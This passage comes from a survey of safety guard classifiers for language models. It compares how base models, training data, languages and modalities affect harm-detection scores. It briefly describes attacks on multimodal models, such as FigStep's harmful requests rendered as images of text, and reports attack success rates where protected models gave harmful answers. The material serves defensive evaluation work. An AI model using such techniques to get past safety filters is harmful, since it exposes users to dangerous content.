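| Aegis | 4.9 | 5.8 | 11.8 |
| XSafety | 36.7 | 36.4 | 37.1 |

Switching between the two larger bases changed the gap by less than a point on four of the five tests. Switching from Qwen2.5 7B to the small base more than doubled the gap on three of them, even though the small guard had the highest English score on RTP-LX (92.3). The same safety data can therefore produce guards that perform equally well in English but very differently in other languages. XSafety is an exception, but most of the other guards in the comparison also lost over 30 points on it, which suggests a problem with the test or its labels.

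Kumar and colleagues also varied the training data, using translated examples, real conversations with chatbots, or both. On PolyGuard's own test set, which is made from the same source as the translated examples, replacing those examples with real conversations lowered the 7B Qwen guard's average score by 20 points, from 85.0 to 64.7. Switching to the 0.5B base while keeping the translated examples lowered the score by less than 3 points.

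On a group of outside tests, by contrast, the base model mattered more than the training data. Changing the data made almost no difference to the 7B guard (74.6 in both cases), while using the smaller base model lowered the score by 4.6 points. A developer who tests a guard only on data resembling its training set could easily overestimate how much the data matters.

*PL-Guard* (Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues, 2025) compared three base models using Polish safety data: Llama Guard 3, which already had safety training in several languages; PLLuM, a Llama model adapted to Polish; and HerBERT, a much smaller and older Polish-only model. The table gives macro F1, converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

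| | Llama Guard 3 8B | PLLuM 8B | HerBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,487 hand-labelled samples | 88.9 | 81.5 | 92.7 |
| Adding 8,029 translated samples | 88.6 | 89.1 | 93.1 |
| Adding 135,497 more from PolyGuard's data | 93.8 | 92.9 | 93.5 |
| All data, same test in English | 83.2 | 87.4 | 63.8 |
| All data, a different Polish test | 83.6 | 69.8 | 82.8 |

The choice of base model changed the Polish score by 11 points when there was little safety data, but by less than 1 point with 150,000 samples. The bases still differed greatly in how much of the Polish training carried over to English. Adding the PolyGuard samples raised PLLuM's English score by 11 points and lowered HerBERT's by 17. Enough safety data in one language can make up for a weak base in that language, but it won't create coverage of languages the base doesn't know.

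PLLuM did poorly on the second Polish test, so the near tie may not mean that the base models are equally good. Adding more data of one kind may hide differences between them on similar prompts but not on new ones.

None of these experiments compared two generations of the same base model. Joshi and colleagues' tests of prompted models are a partial substitute, because prompting involves no safety fine-tuning that could differ between the models. Google's Gemma 2 27B averaged 82.8 on prompts and 83.0 on answers. Its successor, Gemma 3 27B, scored lower on both, with 82.0 on prompts and 79.3 on answers.

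Size mattered more than this change of generation. On prompts, Llama 3.1 scored 77.6 with 8 billion parameters and 84.6 with 405 billion. As with Llama Guard 4, the newer Gemma base didn't bring better results, but this is a single comparison in nine well-supported languages, where there was little room to improve. Gemma's developers may also have changed their own safety training between versions.

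### What the Qwen guards owe to Qwen

Qwen3Guard is the best-known case for inheritance from a base model. Its developers credit the Qwen3 base for its good results in languages with little safety data. This is how they divided its 1.19 million training samples:

| Language | Share of samples |
|---|---|
| Chinese | 26.6% |
| English | 21.9% |
| Korean | 9.9% |
| Indonesian | 5.4% |
| Russian | 5.4% |
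| Japanese | 4.8% |
| Arabic | 4.7% |
| German, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian and Thai | 2.5% to 3.0% each |
| All others | 5.6% |

The last figure is probably a misprint. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* lists the other languages' prompts as 3.06% of the data and their answers as 1.58%. These add up to 4.64%, the only figure that brings the total to 100%. The other languages therefore had about 55,000 samples between them.

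Those samples may cover very few languages. The developers translated the original samples into 15 languages. If the originals were in English and Chinese, the table already lists 11 of those 15 by name, which would leave only four for the "others" row. Most of the 119 languages that Qwen3Guard officially supports would then have no translated safety data.

Guards didn't consistently score higher in languages with more safety data. On RTP-LX, the 8B guard in strict mode scored 90.8 in French, which made up 3% of the data, and 86.2 in Korean, which made up 10%. It scored only 75.3 in Indonesian, despite about 64,000 samples. PolyGuard scored 74.6 in Indonesian, which isn't one of its 17 training languages. Either Indonesian safety data adds little once a guard has learned from other languages, or something about the Indonesian test limits every guard.

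This supports the developers' view that much of the coverage comes from the base model, but doesn't prove it, because they didn't train a guard on another base model with the same data. Their RTP-LX average for the 30 less-covered languages also includes German and Thai, which had about 36,000 and 30,000 safety samples of their own, so it doesn't only measure performance on languages without safety data.

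Wu and colleagues report that guards built on Qwen models generally detect harm better than guards of similar size built on Llama, Mistral or Gemma, and they conclude that the base model is a key factor. But the Qwen-based guards also tended to be trained on much more data. The table lists the guards whose number of training samples is known, leaving out the smaller versions. It includes Octopus, a guard from Alibaba, which also develops Qwen.

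| Guard model | Base family | Training samples | F1, prompts | F1, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | Gemma | 10,500 | 60.5 | 57.9 |
| Llama Guard 1 7B | Llama | 13,997 | 39.9 | 34.7 |
| WildGuard 7B | Mistral | 86,759 | 86.4 | 69.9 |
| Octopus 14B | Qwen | 200,000 | 82.6 | 82.5 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 8B | Llama | 514,617 | 86.0 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Qwen | 1.19 million | 88.4 | 83.6 |
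| PolyGuard 8B | Qwen or Mistral | 1.91 million | 91.2 | 84.2 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | Qwen | 2.80 million | 88.3 | 86.1 |

Scores on answers rise almost steadily with the number of samples, regardless of the base model's family. On prompts, the Llama-based Nemotron guard and the Mistral-based WildGuard both beat the larger, Qwen-based Octopus.

The guard that scored highest on prompts in Wu and colleagues' tests, the 8B PolyGuard, may not be a Qwen model. They list it as based on Qwen2.5, but Kumar and colleagues give the Qwen version 7 billion parameters and the Ministral version 8 billion. Wu and colleagues may have tested the Ministral version, which is based on a Mistral model, or they may have rounded up, since Qwen2.5 7B has about 7.6 billion parameters.

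PolyGuard also had an advantage unrelated to its base model, because part of its training data came from WildChat, the same collection that supplied the real conversations in the test. Overall, the comparison is weak evidence about base families, and it covers only English and Chinese.

The finding that larger versions do better within a family is more convincing, since those versions usually share their training data. On prompts, the 8B PolyGuard beat the 0.5B one by almost 8 points, but the two sizes of YuFeng-XGuard tied, so size doesn't always help.

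### Transfer from 13 languages to 100

An older base model can still cover many languages. *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) builds a guard on XLM-R, a model from about 2019 pretrained on text in 100 languages. The larger version has only 0.56 billion parameters.

To choose the training languages, they translated a set of harmful prompts into all 100 languages and averaged XLM-R's activations for each language. They grouped languages with similar averages into eight clusters and picked one or two well-supported languages from each. They then translated about 30,000 English safety samples into the 13 chosen languages, which included Hindi, Tamil, Swahili and Filipino.

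The CREST paper claims support for 100 languages but reports separate scores for only 14 of the languages left out of the model's safety training: French, Italian, Portuguese and 11 that it classes as low-resource. The table shows F1 scores for the larger version of CREST in English and those 11 languages. The first column is an average over six tests, and each of the other two shows a single test that includes harmless prompts.

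| Language | Average of six tests | Aegis 2.0 | JBB-Behaviors |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (in training) | 86.3 | 85.2 | 78.1 |
| Javanese | 86.3 | 82.2 | 74.9 |
| Slovenian | 86.3 | 84.4 | 74.4 |
| Galician | 86.1 | 83.7 | 77.9 |
| Marathi | 85.6 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| Georgian | 85.0 | 82.6 | 74.2 |
| Thai | 84.7 | 79.8 | 68.6 |
| Sinhala | 84.1 | 82.4 | 72.7 |
| Afrikaans | 84.0 | 80.2 | 75.0 |
| Hausa | 83.9 | 78.3 | 71.5 |
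| Pashto | 83.7 | 80.5 | 73.7 |
| Icelandic | 82.6 | 78.0 | 74.4 |

The 11 languages trail English by only 1.6 points on average, but this understates the gap because three of the six tests contain only harmful prompts and so can't penalize false alarms. The average gap is 3.9 points on Aegis 2.0 and 4.4 on JBB-Behaviors, which combines 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on similar topics. A classifier that flagged all 200 would score 66.7. CREST scored only slightly higher in Thai (68.6), and its smaller version fell below that baseline in both Thai (62.4) and Hausa (66.4).

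Bansal and Mishra also tested how much safety data in the target language adds. In Assamese, a guard trained only on Assamese scored 84.7, while one trained only on Hindi scored 83.9. In Sindhi, the Hindi guard did slightly better than one trained on Sindhi (86.1 against 85.6).

The reverse didn't work as well. Across 15 Indian languages, the Hindi guard averaged 85.6 and the Sindhi guard only 78.0. Training seems to carry over best from a language the base model already knows well. It also helps if the languages are related. On six Indian languages, a guard trained on Chinese averaged 82.7, compared with 86.3 for the Hindi guard. Training on both Chinese and Hindi raised the average to 87.6.

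The non-English training data and nearly all these tests were machine-translated, so the guard may have learned to handle the style of machine translation as well as the languages. The larger version scored only 56.8 on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a test that wasn't made by translation. This suggests weak transfer to harms that depend on local culture, which the guard is unlikely to learn from translated English examples.

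Even with these weaknesses, CREST is evidence that breadth of pretraining matters more than a base model's age. In French, Italian, German, Portuguese and Spanish, it scored within about a point of the small PolyGuard, which has a much newer base of similar size and far more safety data. PolyGuard's safety data covered all five languages, while CREST's didn't include French, Italian or Portuguese.

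### Training a model to reason consistently

Developers can also change how a guard learns from its data. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built ConsistentGuard from Qwen2.5 3B and only 1,000 English examples (*Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment*). They first trained the model to imitate a larger model's reasoning about whether a request is harmful, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts and varied reasoning of a suitable length.

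The reinforcement learning used no Bengali but greatly improved detection in that language. On SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 harmful prompts, F1 in Bengali rose from 69.3 to 89.5, which corresponds to catching about 81 of the prompts instead of 53, while English stayed at about 94. The test can't show whether false positives also rose.

The last stage was meant to make the reasoning consistent across languages. The researchers translated their examples into French, Chinese, Japanese, Bengali and Hindi, and looked for prompts that the model judged correctly in one language but wrongly in another. They then trained it to prefer the successful reasoning in the language where it had failed. For each such prompt, the model minimises

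L = −log σ(β log[π(w|q) / π₀(w|q)] − β log[π(l|q) / π₀(l|q)]) + KL(π(a) ‖ π₀(a))

q is the prompt in the language where the model failed, w is the successful reasoning and l is the failed reasoning. π gives the probabilities from the model in training, and π₀ gives those from before this stage. σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the model responds to differences. The first term shrinks as w becomes more likely and l less likely. The second term measures how far two sets of probabilities differ, and it penalises changes to the model's probabilities for a, the example it already handled well.

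The table shows macro F1 before and after this stage.

| | English | French | Chinese | Japanese | Bengali | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation, before | 77.4 | 77.7 | 77.5 | 76.4 | 71.2 | 72.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation, after | 78.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 | 77.5 | 72.1 | 73.3 |
| ToxicChat, before | 84.9 | 83.2 | 81.4 | 80.6 | 72.9 | 73.7 |
| ToxicChat, after | 84.3 | 82.4 | 82.3 | 81.2 | 73.6 | 73.8 |

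Bengali and Hindi gained at most 1.3 points. On OpenAI Moderation, English gained more than either, so both languages' gaps with English grew slightly. On ToxicChat, the gaps shrank by about a point, but at least half of that came from a drop in English performance. Chen and colleagues attribute the small effect to a shortage of parallel text.

They also suggest that the base model limits the result, because scores fell less in Bengali and Hindi for guards built on Llama models. GuardReasoner, a reasoning guard of the same size, scored 5.8 points lower on ToxicChat in Hindi than in English, compared with 10.5 points lower for ConsistentGuard. In Bengali, however, both scored more than 10 points lower than in English. ConsistentGuard trained on 1,000 of the 127,600 examples GuardReasoner used, and by a different method, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the base model either.

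### Better models also produce the safety data

Progress in general-purpose models can narrow the gap even if a guard's own base stays the same, because developers now use such models to make much of their safety data. Qwen3Guard's developers had several Qwen models vote on labels, and the results matched human labels with an F1 above 0.9. They also translated the samples with Qwen-MT. Bansal and Mishra used GPT-4.1 for most low-resource languages because the other translation systems they tried were too inaccurate. As models learn more languages, translated safety data should become cheaper and more accurate in languages where it is now poor.

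Better translation may not improve guards by much, though. When Kumar and colleagues removed low-quality translations from PolyGuard's training data, the Qwen and Ministral versions responded in opposite ways. They suspect the bad translations had helped the Qwen version cope with badly written text in the tests. Their data covered only 17 fairly well-supported languages, so removing bad translations could have a larger effect in languages where translations often lose the meaning entirely.

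## Has multimodal training closed the gap for images, audio and video?

Safety training in a few languages carries over fairly well to others that the base model knows. It could also carry over to images and sound if the base model represents them much as it represents text, which it does to some extent. In one experiment, a guard's F1 on images was only 1.5 points lower when its developers left images out of its safety training. Guards have also improved quickly. Meta's first guard for images, from 2024, flagged nothing in three test sets of harmful and harmless pictures, while Mistral's 2026 guard averaged an F1 of 83.8 on the same sets. But a general-purpose multimodal model is not automatically a good classifier, and some of the highest published scores come from tests with no harmless items. Researchers have barely tested guards on images or speech in languages other than English.

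### Turning images and sound into something like words

Multimodal models turn pictures into lists of numbers like the ones they use for pieces of text. In a common design, the model cuts an image into small squares, and a network called a vision encoder describes each square with a list of numbers. A further step converts these lists into the format that the model uses for words:

zᵢ = W f(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the i-th square, f is the vision encoder and W is a grid of learned weights. The model's layers process the z's together with the words of the user's question. The model handles sound similarly, using short stretches of a recording in place of squares. Training on captioned pictures and transcribed speech rewards the model for predicting the right words from the image or audio, which should make its activations for a photo of a pistol and the word "pistol" more similar.

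Verma and colleagues looked for such similarities when they chose layers for their probes. They compared pictures with captions in Molmo-7B and recordings with transcripts in LLaMA-Omni 8B. Matching pairs stood out most from mismatched ones in layer 22 of 28 for images and layer 21 of 32 for audio. However, Molmo wrote the captions itself. They described what it had already recognised in each picture, so the match may look closer than it would with human-written captions.

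If harm looks similar in text and pictures at such a layer, a classifier that learns to detect it in one should also detect it in the other. Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025), who built the December 2025 OmniGuard, tested this directly using Qwen2.5-Omni, a general-purpose model for text, images, video and audio. They fine-tuned it several times, each time leaving out the safety data for one modality. The table shows the F1 scores.

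| Tested on | Modality included in safety training | Modality left out |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 88.1 | 84.7 |
| Images | 78.3 | 76.8 |
| Video | 78.9 | 76.6 |
| Audio | 64.6 | 65.1 |

The paper gives the averages as 81.8 and 79.4, but those figures match only the first three rows. With audio included, the averages are 77.5 and 75.8.

This experiment is the best available evidence that safety training carries over between modalities. Without any safety training, the same base model averaged 56.3 on three sets of images. If the experiment used those sets, safety training on only text, video and audio raised the image score by about 20 points.

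Some of the transfer was easy, though. When the developers left out video, they still trained the guard on images. One of the two audio sets consisted of written prompts converted to speech by software, and the guard had trained on other prompts from the same collection. Leaving out the text data made the guard worse on these spoken prompts, which suggests that it classified them largely by their words.

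### Where the harm is

Harm can be in what a picture shows, in words written inside it, or only in the combination of picture and message, and each case requires a different ability from the base model. The guard has to recognise what a photograph of a mutilated body shows. FigStep, a set of 500 attacks, presents harmful requests as pictures of text, so the guard has to read the text before it can judge the request. In the third case, the picture and the message may each be harmless alone. Zhu, Wen and colleagues give the example of the message "I want to fly" with a picture of a person standing on a rooftop, which together suggest suicide.

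Some test sets pair a neutral picture with an openly harmful message. A text-only guard can catch these messages, so high scores on such sets are weak evidence of multimodal ability.

A guard can do well on one kind of input and badly on another. LlavaGuard, which specializes in judging images, averaged an F1 of 70.9 on the three image sets in Zhu, Wen and colleagues' tests, but it caught only 18.46% of harmful combinations of images and queries in Verma and colleagues' tests. Llama Guard 3 Vision, Meta's first guard for images, scored an F1 of 0 on the same image sets but caught 47.36% of the combinations.

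The location of the harm also affects how easily it gets past a protected model's own refusals. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 openly available models on harmful pairs of images and text. When the harm was mainly in the image, the models gave harmful answers to 21% of the pairs with ordinary pictures, 35% of those with pictures of text, and 40% of those with images that combined a picture with text. Written words seem to make the harmful intent easier for the models to understand, and so to act on.

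### From Llama Guard 3 Vision to Shieldstral

A text-only guard can screen a picture or recording only if another system first turns it into text. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that transcribing speech discards a hostile tone, urgency and background sounds. The paper's guard and the other multimodal ones process the original input instead.

Verma and colleagues' probe for images seems to perform far better than Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision. They report that the probe averaged 95.44% accuracy on six sets of images with queries, compared with 47.36% for Llama Guard. But all six sets contain only attacks, so accuracy here is just recall and doesn't measure false alarms.

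This is a serious concern because Verma and colleagues trained the probe on 3,024 harmful pairs and only 517 harmless ones, a mix that could teach a classifier to flag too much. They also trained another classifier, VLMGuard, on the same data. It averaged 88.74%, beating Llama Guard 3 Vision by 41 points, compared with 48 for the probe. Most of the probe's lead therefore probably comes from the training data and not from the choice of a shared layer.

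Llama Guard 3 Vision does have a real weakness with combined harm. It caught about 32% of the attacks in MM-SafetyBench, where the query looks harmless without its picture. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, give the same guard an F1 of 0.48 on MM-SafetyBench. With no harmless items, precision is 100% and F1 depends only on recall, r:

F1 = 2r / (1 + r)

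A recall of 32% gives an F1 of 0.48, so the two studies agree.

VLGuard, UnsafeBench and LlavaGuard's test set are better for comparing guards because they mix harmful and harmless images and several teams have used all three. The table shows the average F1 across them. The evaluations used different prompts and slightly different selections of images, so differences of a few points mean little.

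| Guard | Date | Average F1 | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 2024 | 0 | Zhu, Wen and colleagues |
| Llama Guard 4 | April 2025 | 20.9 | Zhu, Liu and colleagues |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | 2025 | 74.7 | Zhu, Liu and colleagues |
| The December 2025 OmniGuard | December 2025 | 77.6 | Mistral |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | 2026 | 76.0 | Its developers |
| Shieldstral | August 2026 | 83.8 | Its developers |

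A classifier that flagged every image would score about 52. The two Llama Guards score lower because they flagged too few images, not because their base models couldn't process them. Meta designed Llama Guard 3 Vision to check conversations about images, not images on their own. It labelled every image safe, but its accuracy was 64.2% because most of the images were harmless. *Shieldstral* also attributes the weaker results of Llama Guard 4 and Nemotron 3.5 on images alone to their being designed for conversations.

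Llama Guard 4 looks much better when the tests include a user's request. In Singh and colleagues' tests, it had an F1 score of 0.65 on VLGuard, up from 0.35 for Llama Guard 3 Vision, and 0.61 on MM-SafetyBench, up from 0.48. According to *SalamahBench* (2026), Meta trained Llama Guard 4 on data from both the text and vision versions of Llama Guard 3, and added examples with several images. Llama Guard 4 therefore improved on images even though it got worse in languages other than English.

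Shieldstral deals with the mismatch between conversations and bare images by letting the operator write the policy as a question. Mistral AI gives examples such as whether an image is safe to show to a minor. The guard's final score, s, compares its raw scores for the answers "yes" and "no":

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

Mistral fine-tuned only the language-model part of the base model during safety training, so Shieldstral processes visual input with the vision encoder it inherited. The safety training taught it to assess whether that input is safe.

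It's harder to tell whether newer guards also block fewer harmless images. Singh and colleagues tested this on scanned documents, school diagrams and exam questions with pictures. Nemotron 3.5 wrongly flagged an average of 3.0% of them, and Llama Guard 4 flagged 2.6%. Most of Nemotron's errors were on documents, which can resemble private records. These rates are low, but ordinary diagrams are easy to recognize as harmless. A fairer test, like XSTest for text, would use harmless pictures that resemble harmful ones, such as a surgical photograph or a film still of a fight.

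### Is multimodal understanding enough?

A newer multimodal base can improve a classifier without extra safety data only if understanding images also brings some ability to judge whether they are harmful. Zhu, Liu and colleagues present seemingly strong evidence that it doesn't. They compared their guard, built on Qwen2.5-Omni 7B and trained on 181,000 safety samples, with Qwen3-Omni-30B, a newer and larger general-purpose model without guard training. The table shows average F1 for harmful prompts.

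| | GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | Qwen3-Omni-30B, prompted only |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 82.0 | 76.9 |
| Images | 92.4 | 47.4 |
| Video | 81.2 | 45.4 |
| Audio | 86.0 | 83.6 |

The general-purpose model comes close on text and audio but is far behind on images and video. It accepts all four, so being able to process a modality was evidently not enough to close the gap.

The guard's 92.4 on images is partly due to how Zhu, Liu and colleagues averaged its scores. They weighted each test set by size, so SPA-VL, a set of images with questions, makes up nearly half of the average. The guard scored 99.6 on SPA-VL, which also supplied some of its training data. An unweighted average of the five image sets gives the guard 84.1 and the general-purpose model 37.4, so the guard is still well ahead.

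A stronger objection is that the general-purpose model wasn't given the policy it had to apply. It was instructed to judge whether "the human user's request" was harmful, with no list of what counts as harm. The guard had learned from thousands of labelled examples which images and videos its developers wanted it to flag. Qwen3-Omni scored 0 on UCF-Crime, a set of surveillance videos of events such as fights and explosions. It may well have recognised the fights but not flagged them because a video of a fight isn't a harmful request. In another set, the Fake Video Corpus, the correct label depends on whether a video has been debunked, and a model could hardly infer that criterion from the word "harmful".

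Other results support this objection. On the three image sets in the earlier table, Qwen3-Omni averaged 26.2, while Zhu, Wen and colleagues measured 56.3 for the older and smaller Qwen2.5-Omni 7B. The newer model is unlikely to understand images less than half as well, so the difference probably comes from the instructions and how each team ran the test.

Larger general-purpose models did better still. In Zhu, Wen and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-VL-72B averaged 74.3 and Qwen3-VL-235B averaged 75.2, similar to the tuned December 2025 OmniGuard (about 75). A base model can therefore already have nearly all the ability needed to classify these images. But few operators would screen every message with a 235-billion-parameter model.

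The policy doesn't explain everything. HoliSafe pairs images with messages, so the instruction to judge a request makes sense there. It also isn't among the sources of GuardReasoner-Omni's training data. On HoliSafe, GuardReasoner-Omni scored 92.6 and Qwen3-Omni scored 55.2. Some of this gap may come from different definitions of harm, but it suggests that the untuned model also misses harm that arises from the combination of an image and a message.

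Comparing the same base before and after safety training gives a better estimate of what the training adds:

| Base model and test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, three image sets | 56 | 75 |
| Gemma 3 4B, VLGuard | 75 | 90 |
| Gemma 3 4B, MM-SafetyBench | 60 | 71 |

The first row is from Zhu, Wen and colleagues, and the other two are from Singh and colleagues, whose guard is Nemotron 3.5. The gains are 11 to 19 points, much less than the 45-point gap between GuardReasoner-Omni and Qwen3-Omni. Gemma 3 scored 75 on VLGuard without guard training, higher than the 65 scored by Llama Guard 4, which had it. This suggests that a good base model can matter more than specialised training on an older or less suitable one.

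An untuned model can also fail to flag harm in text. *Shieldstral* reports that its base model, before safety training, never flagged a violation in a text-only test of specific policies. Training on public safety data raised its F1 from 0 to 61.1, although that data contained none of the test's policies. The base model must have already understood most of the text but lacked a tendency to answer "yes" when a text broke the rule in the question.

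Safety training can also make some abilities worse. Zhu, Wen and colleagues trained one version of their guard on labels without written explanations. It improved on text, images, video and audio separately, but its accuracy fell on test sets that combine text with video or with audio. Similarly, the English-only guard did worse across languages than its own base model. When the training data included explanations, Zhu, Wen and colleagues' guard improved on the combinations too. The combined sets contain only harmful items, so the drop means the label-only version missed more harm, but it might also have raised fewer false alarms.

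### How much safety data each modality has

Safety data is much scarcer for some modalities than for others. Zhu, Wen and colleagues list these sources for training the December 2025 OmniGuard:

| Modality | Items |
|---|---|
| Text | 149,034 |
| Video | 60,340 |
| Audio | 23,617 |
| Images | 14,679 |
| Text with an image | 2,240 |
| Text with video or audio | None |

There appears to be more video data than image data, but 85% of the video data comes from one collection of AI-generated clips. Ten thousand of the audio items are written prompts that a speech program read aloud. Data for recognising harm in combinations of inputs is the rarest.

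Mistral had far more data, about 49.6 million text samples and 4.5 million multimodal ones. *Shieldstral* explains that harmful images are harder to collect than harmful text, and that developers can't simply have a language model produce more. The team added harmless pictures from general image collections and generated about 2,000 ways of asking whether an image breaks a rule. So many of the 4.5 million samples are new questions about existing pictures, which help a guard apply different policies but don't show it new kinds of harm.

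Better base models may ease this shortage less than the one in languages other than English. A developer can translate an English safety dataset into Swahili with a general-purpose model, or turn it into speech. But a text dataset doesn't contain the pictures that a guard must judge. Singh and colleagues had staff find real photographs and write prompts for them, because existing collections relied heavily on synthetic images that were often blurry.

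### Speech and video

Scores for audio look the most encouraging, and the shared representation may explain much of this. Verma and colleagues trained an audio probe on speech versions of their English text examples. It caught 91.14% of the harmful requests in AIAH, a set of 350 spoken prompts. On five other sets of harmful prompts converted to speech, it averaged 95.3%, compared with 91.7% for their text probe on the written versions.

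However, on the one spoken set that also contained harmless items, a collection of online comments, the audio probe's accuracy was 82.0%, compared with 93.2% for the text probe. This could be because the audio probe flags too readily, which would give it high recall on harmful sets and lower accuracy on a mixed one. The two probes also had different base models, so speech itself may not be the cause of the difference.

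GuardReasoner-Omni's audio average has a similar problem. Zhu, Liu and colleagues report near-perfect scores for it on AdvBench and Jailbreak-AudioBench, but the general-purpose Qwen3-Omni also scored about 99.8 on both. Test sets that easy can't show whether safety training helps. On a harder set from NVIDIA, Qwen3-Omni beat the guard 82.4 to 80.3. That set appears to be a spoken version of Aegis 2.0, since both have 1,928 prompts. If so, the guard lost 6 points between text and speech, while the general-purpose model lost none.

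Real speech seems much harder for guards to classify than text read aloud by a program. MuTox is a set of recordings labelled for toxicity, including insults that depend on how someone says them. GuardReasoner-Omni scored 45.4 on it, and the December 2025 OmniGuard scored 43.7 on its English part, compared with 87.8 on synthetic speech. Toxic clips appear to be a small minority in MuTox, which lowers F1, but both guards clearly did worse on the recordings. Most spoken tests therefore measure whether a guard can recognise harmful sentences when they are read aloud, and few test whether it can recognise a threat from the speaker's tone.

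Results for video depend heavily on the kind of harm. GuardReasoner-Omni scored 95.9 on XD-Violence and 89.9 on UCF-Crime, which both contain visible events. It scored 57.9 on SafeSora, which pairs AI-generated videos with their prompts. Llama Guard 4 doesn't natively support video, so Zhu, Liu and colleagues gave it 16 frames from each clip and flagged the clip if the model flagged any of them. This method can find a weapon in a single frame but can miss harm that depends on the order of events, such as instructions for assembling a device.

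Several recent guards can't screen audio or video directly. Shieldstral accepts only text and images, and Nemotron 3.5 accepts one image at a time.

### Images and speech in other languages

A guard that handles Arabic text and English-language pictures won't necessarily handle a picture of Arabic text. Developers have hardly tested such combinations. Singh and colleagues translated their image-and-text training data from English into 12 languages, but all their multilingual tests are text-only. Shieldstral's image tests are all in English. The December 2025 OmniGuard keeps only the English part of MuTox's training data, and GuardReasoner-Omni reports no results by language.

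Studies of how protected models respond to combinations of images and text at least show what classifiers will have to deal with. *MSTS* (Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) presents a test in 11 languages whose prompts are harmful only when image and text appear together. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026) describes how MSTS separates models that are safe by design, because they recognised the risk, from those that are safe by accident, because they didn't understand the prompt. The Japanese study likewise measures image recognition separately from the safety of the answer.

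*Lingua-SafetyBench* is much larger, with 100,440 harmful image-text pairs in ten languages. Shi and colleagues treat English and Chinese as high-resource and the other eight as lower-resource. They use "lower-resource" loosely, since the eight include German, Spanish and Japanese but no low-resource language like Swahili or Yoruba. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful pairs to which a model gave a harmful answer.

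Attacks succeeded more often in the lower-resource languages when the harm was mainly in the text (47.9% against 44.1%), but more often in English and Chinese when it was mainly in the image (34.4% against 31.7%). Shi and colleagues suggest that models often fail to read or interpret harmful images with text in the other languages. In one example, a model followed an English request about malware but misread the Arabic version and gave an irrelevant answer.

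Newer models are losing this accidental protection. The table shows attack success rates for three generations of Qwen's vision-language models, averaged over the sizes tested.

| | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm mainly in text: English and Chinese | 67.8% | 49.7% | 23.8% |
| Harm mainly in text: eight other languages | 70.3% | 56.6% | 35.7% |
| Harm mainly in image: English and Chinese | 43.6% | 37.8% | 26.4% |
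| Harm mainly in image: eight other languages | 35.9% | 37.4% | 29.8% |

Every language group became safer overall, but English and Chinese improved faster than the eight other languages. When the harm was in the text, the gap between them grew from 2.5 points to 11.9. When the harm was in the image, the eight other languages were 7.7 points safer than English and Chinese in the first generation but 3.5 points less safe in the third.

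These figures reflect both better understanding and changes in Qwen's safety training, and the model sizes differ between generations. They measure refusals rather than classification, so a guard built on Qwen3-VL might not have the same gap. But an operator can't rely on the protected model to misunderstand a harmful picture in Arabic or Finnish, and the published tests don't show whether any of these guards would flag it.

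## Which languages and local harms does broad training still miss?

People speak more than 7,000 languages, but the guard models that support the most languages cover between 100 and 132, and most of these models have published test results in far fewer. Guards score much lower in African languages. On a test of African safety policies, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard 20B had an F1 of 97 in English but 78 when the policies and conversations were in African languages. Guards also miss some harms that depend on local knowledge, even when the request is in English.

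### Spoken, supported and tested languages

Qwen3Guard's list of 119 languages and dialects amounts to less than 2% of the world's living languages. The count of living languages comes from the 2026 edition of Ethnologue, the source used by Our World in Data's *living languages*.

That figure overstates the gap for most people, since many of the missing languages have few speakers. But a language can have tens of millions of speakers and still have little text online. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Oromo, an Ethiopian language with about 37 million speakers. MADLAD, a large collection of web text, has 88 megabytes of Oromo, compared with 2,400 megabytes of Swahili.

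| Guard model | Languages claimed | Languages in safety data | Languages tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 119 | About 17 | About 40 |
| CREST | 100 | 13 | 14 outside its safety data |
| HaloGuard 1.0 | 46 | 46 | 17 |

On the longest lists of supported languages, "supported" usually means only that the base model saw the language in pretraining. Bansal and Mishra, for example, rely on transfer from 13 languages to cover the other 87 on CREST's list. Burkert and colleagues sort languages into three tiers of support. The top tier contains languages for which every major AI company does dedicated training and testing after pretraining. Languages in the middle tier have a meaningful share of the pretraining data but lack that further training and testing, and those in the lowest tier also have little pretraining data. All three tiers exclude languages without a widely accepted written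 standard, such as Kurdish.

A newer guard can have safety data in fewer languages than its predecessor. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), released in November, is a guard for model answers. Its multilingual version takes all its non-English training data from PolyGuard's 17-language collection, whereas *HaloGuard 1.0* had safety data in 46 languages.

*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, has the widest language coverage, with tests in 133 languages. It tests for attacks on AI agents, such as stealing passwords or misusing tools, but leaves out ordinary harmful content such as violence and drugs. The company's four guards all had an F1 of at least 94 on the two tests it built, and the largest scored 91.3 on a test adapted from other researchers' examples. But the adapted test has only 3,435 items, with more per language in English, Chinese and the other major languages. By a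 rough count, each of the 120 least-covered languages has about 15 items, too few to show whether a guard works in any one of them.

Guards can also miss much of what people write in a supported language. HaloGuard 1.0's developers instructed their translation models to write Hindi only in its own script, although many people type it in Latin letters. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) points out a similar gap in Bangla, where the developers of PolyGuard and Nemotron Safety Guard v3 did not directly study Banglish (Bangla in Latin letters), mixtures of Bangla and English, or regional varieties.

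### Two tests in African languages

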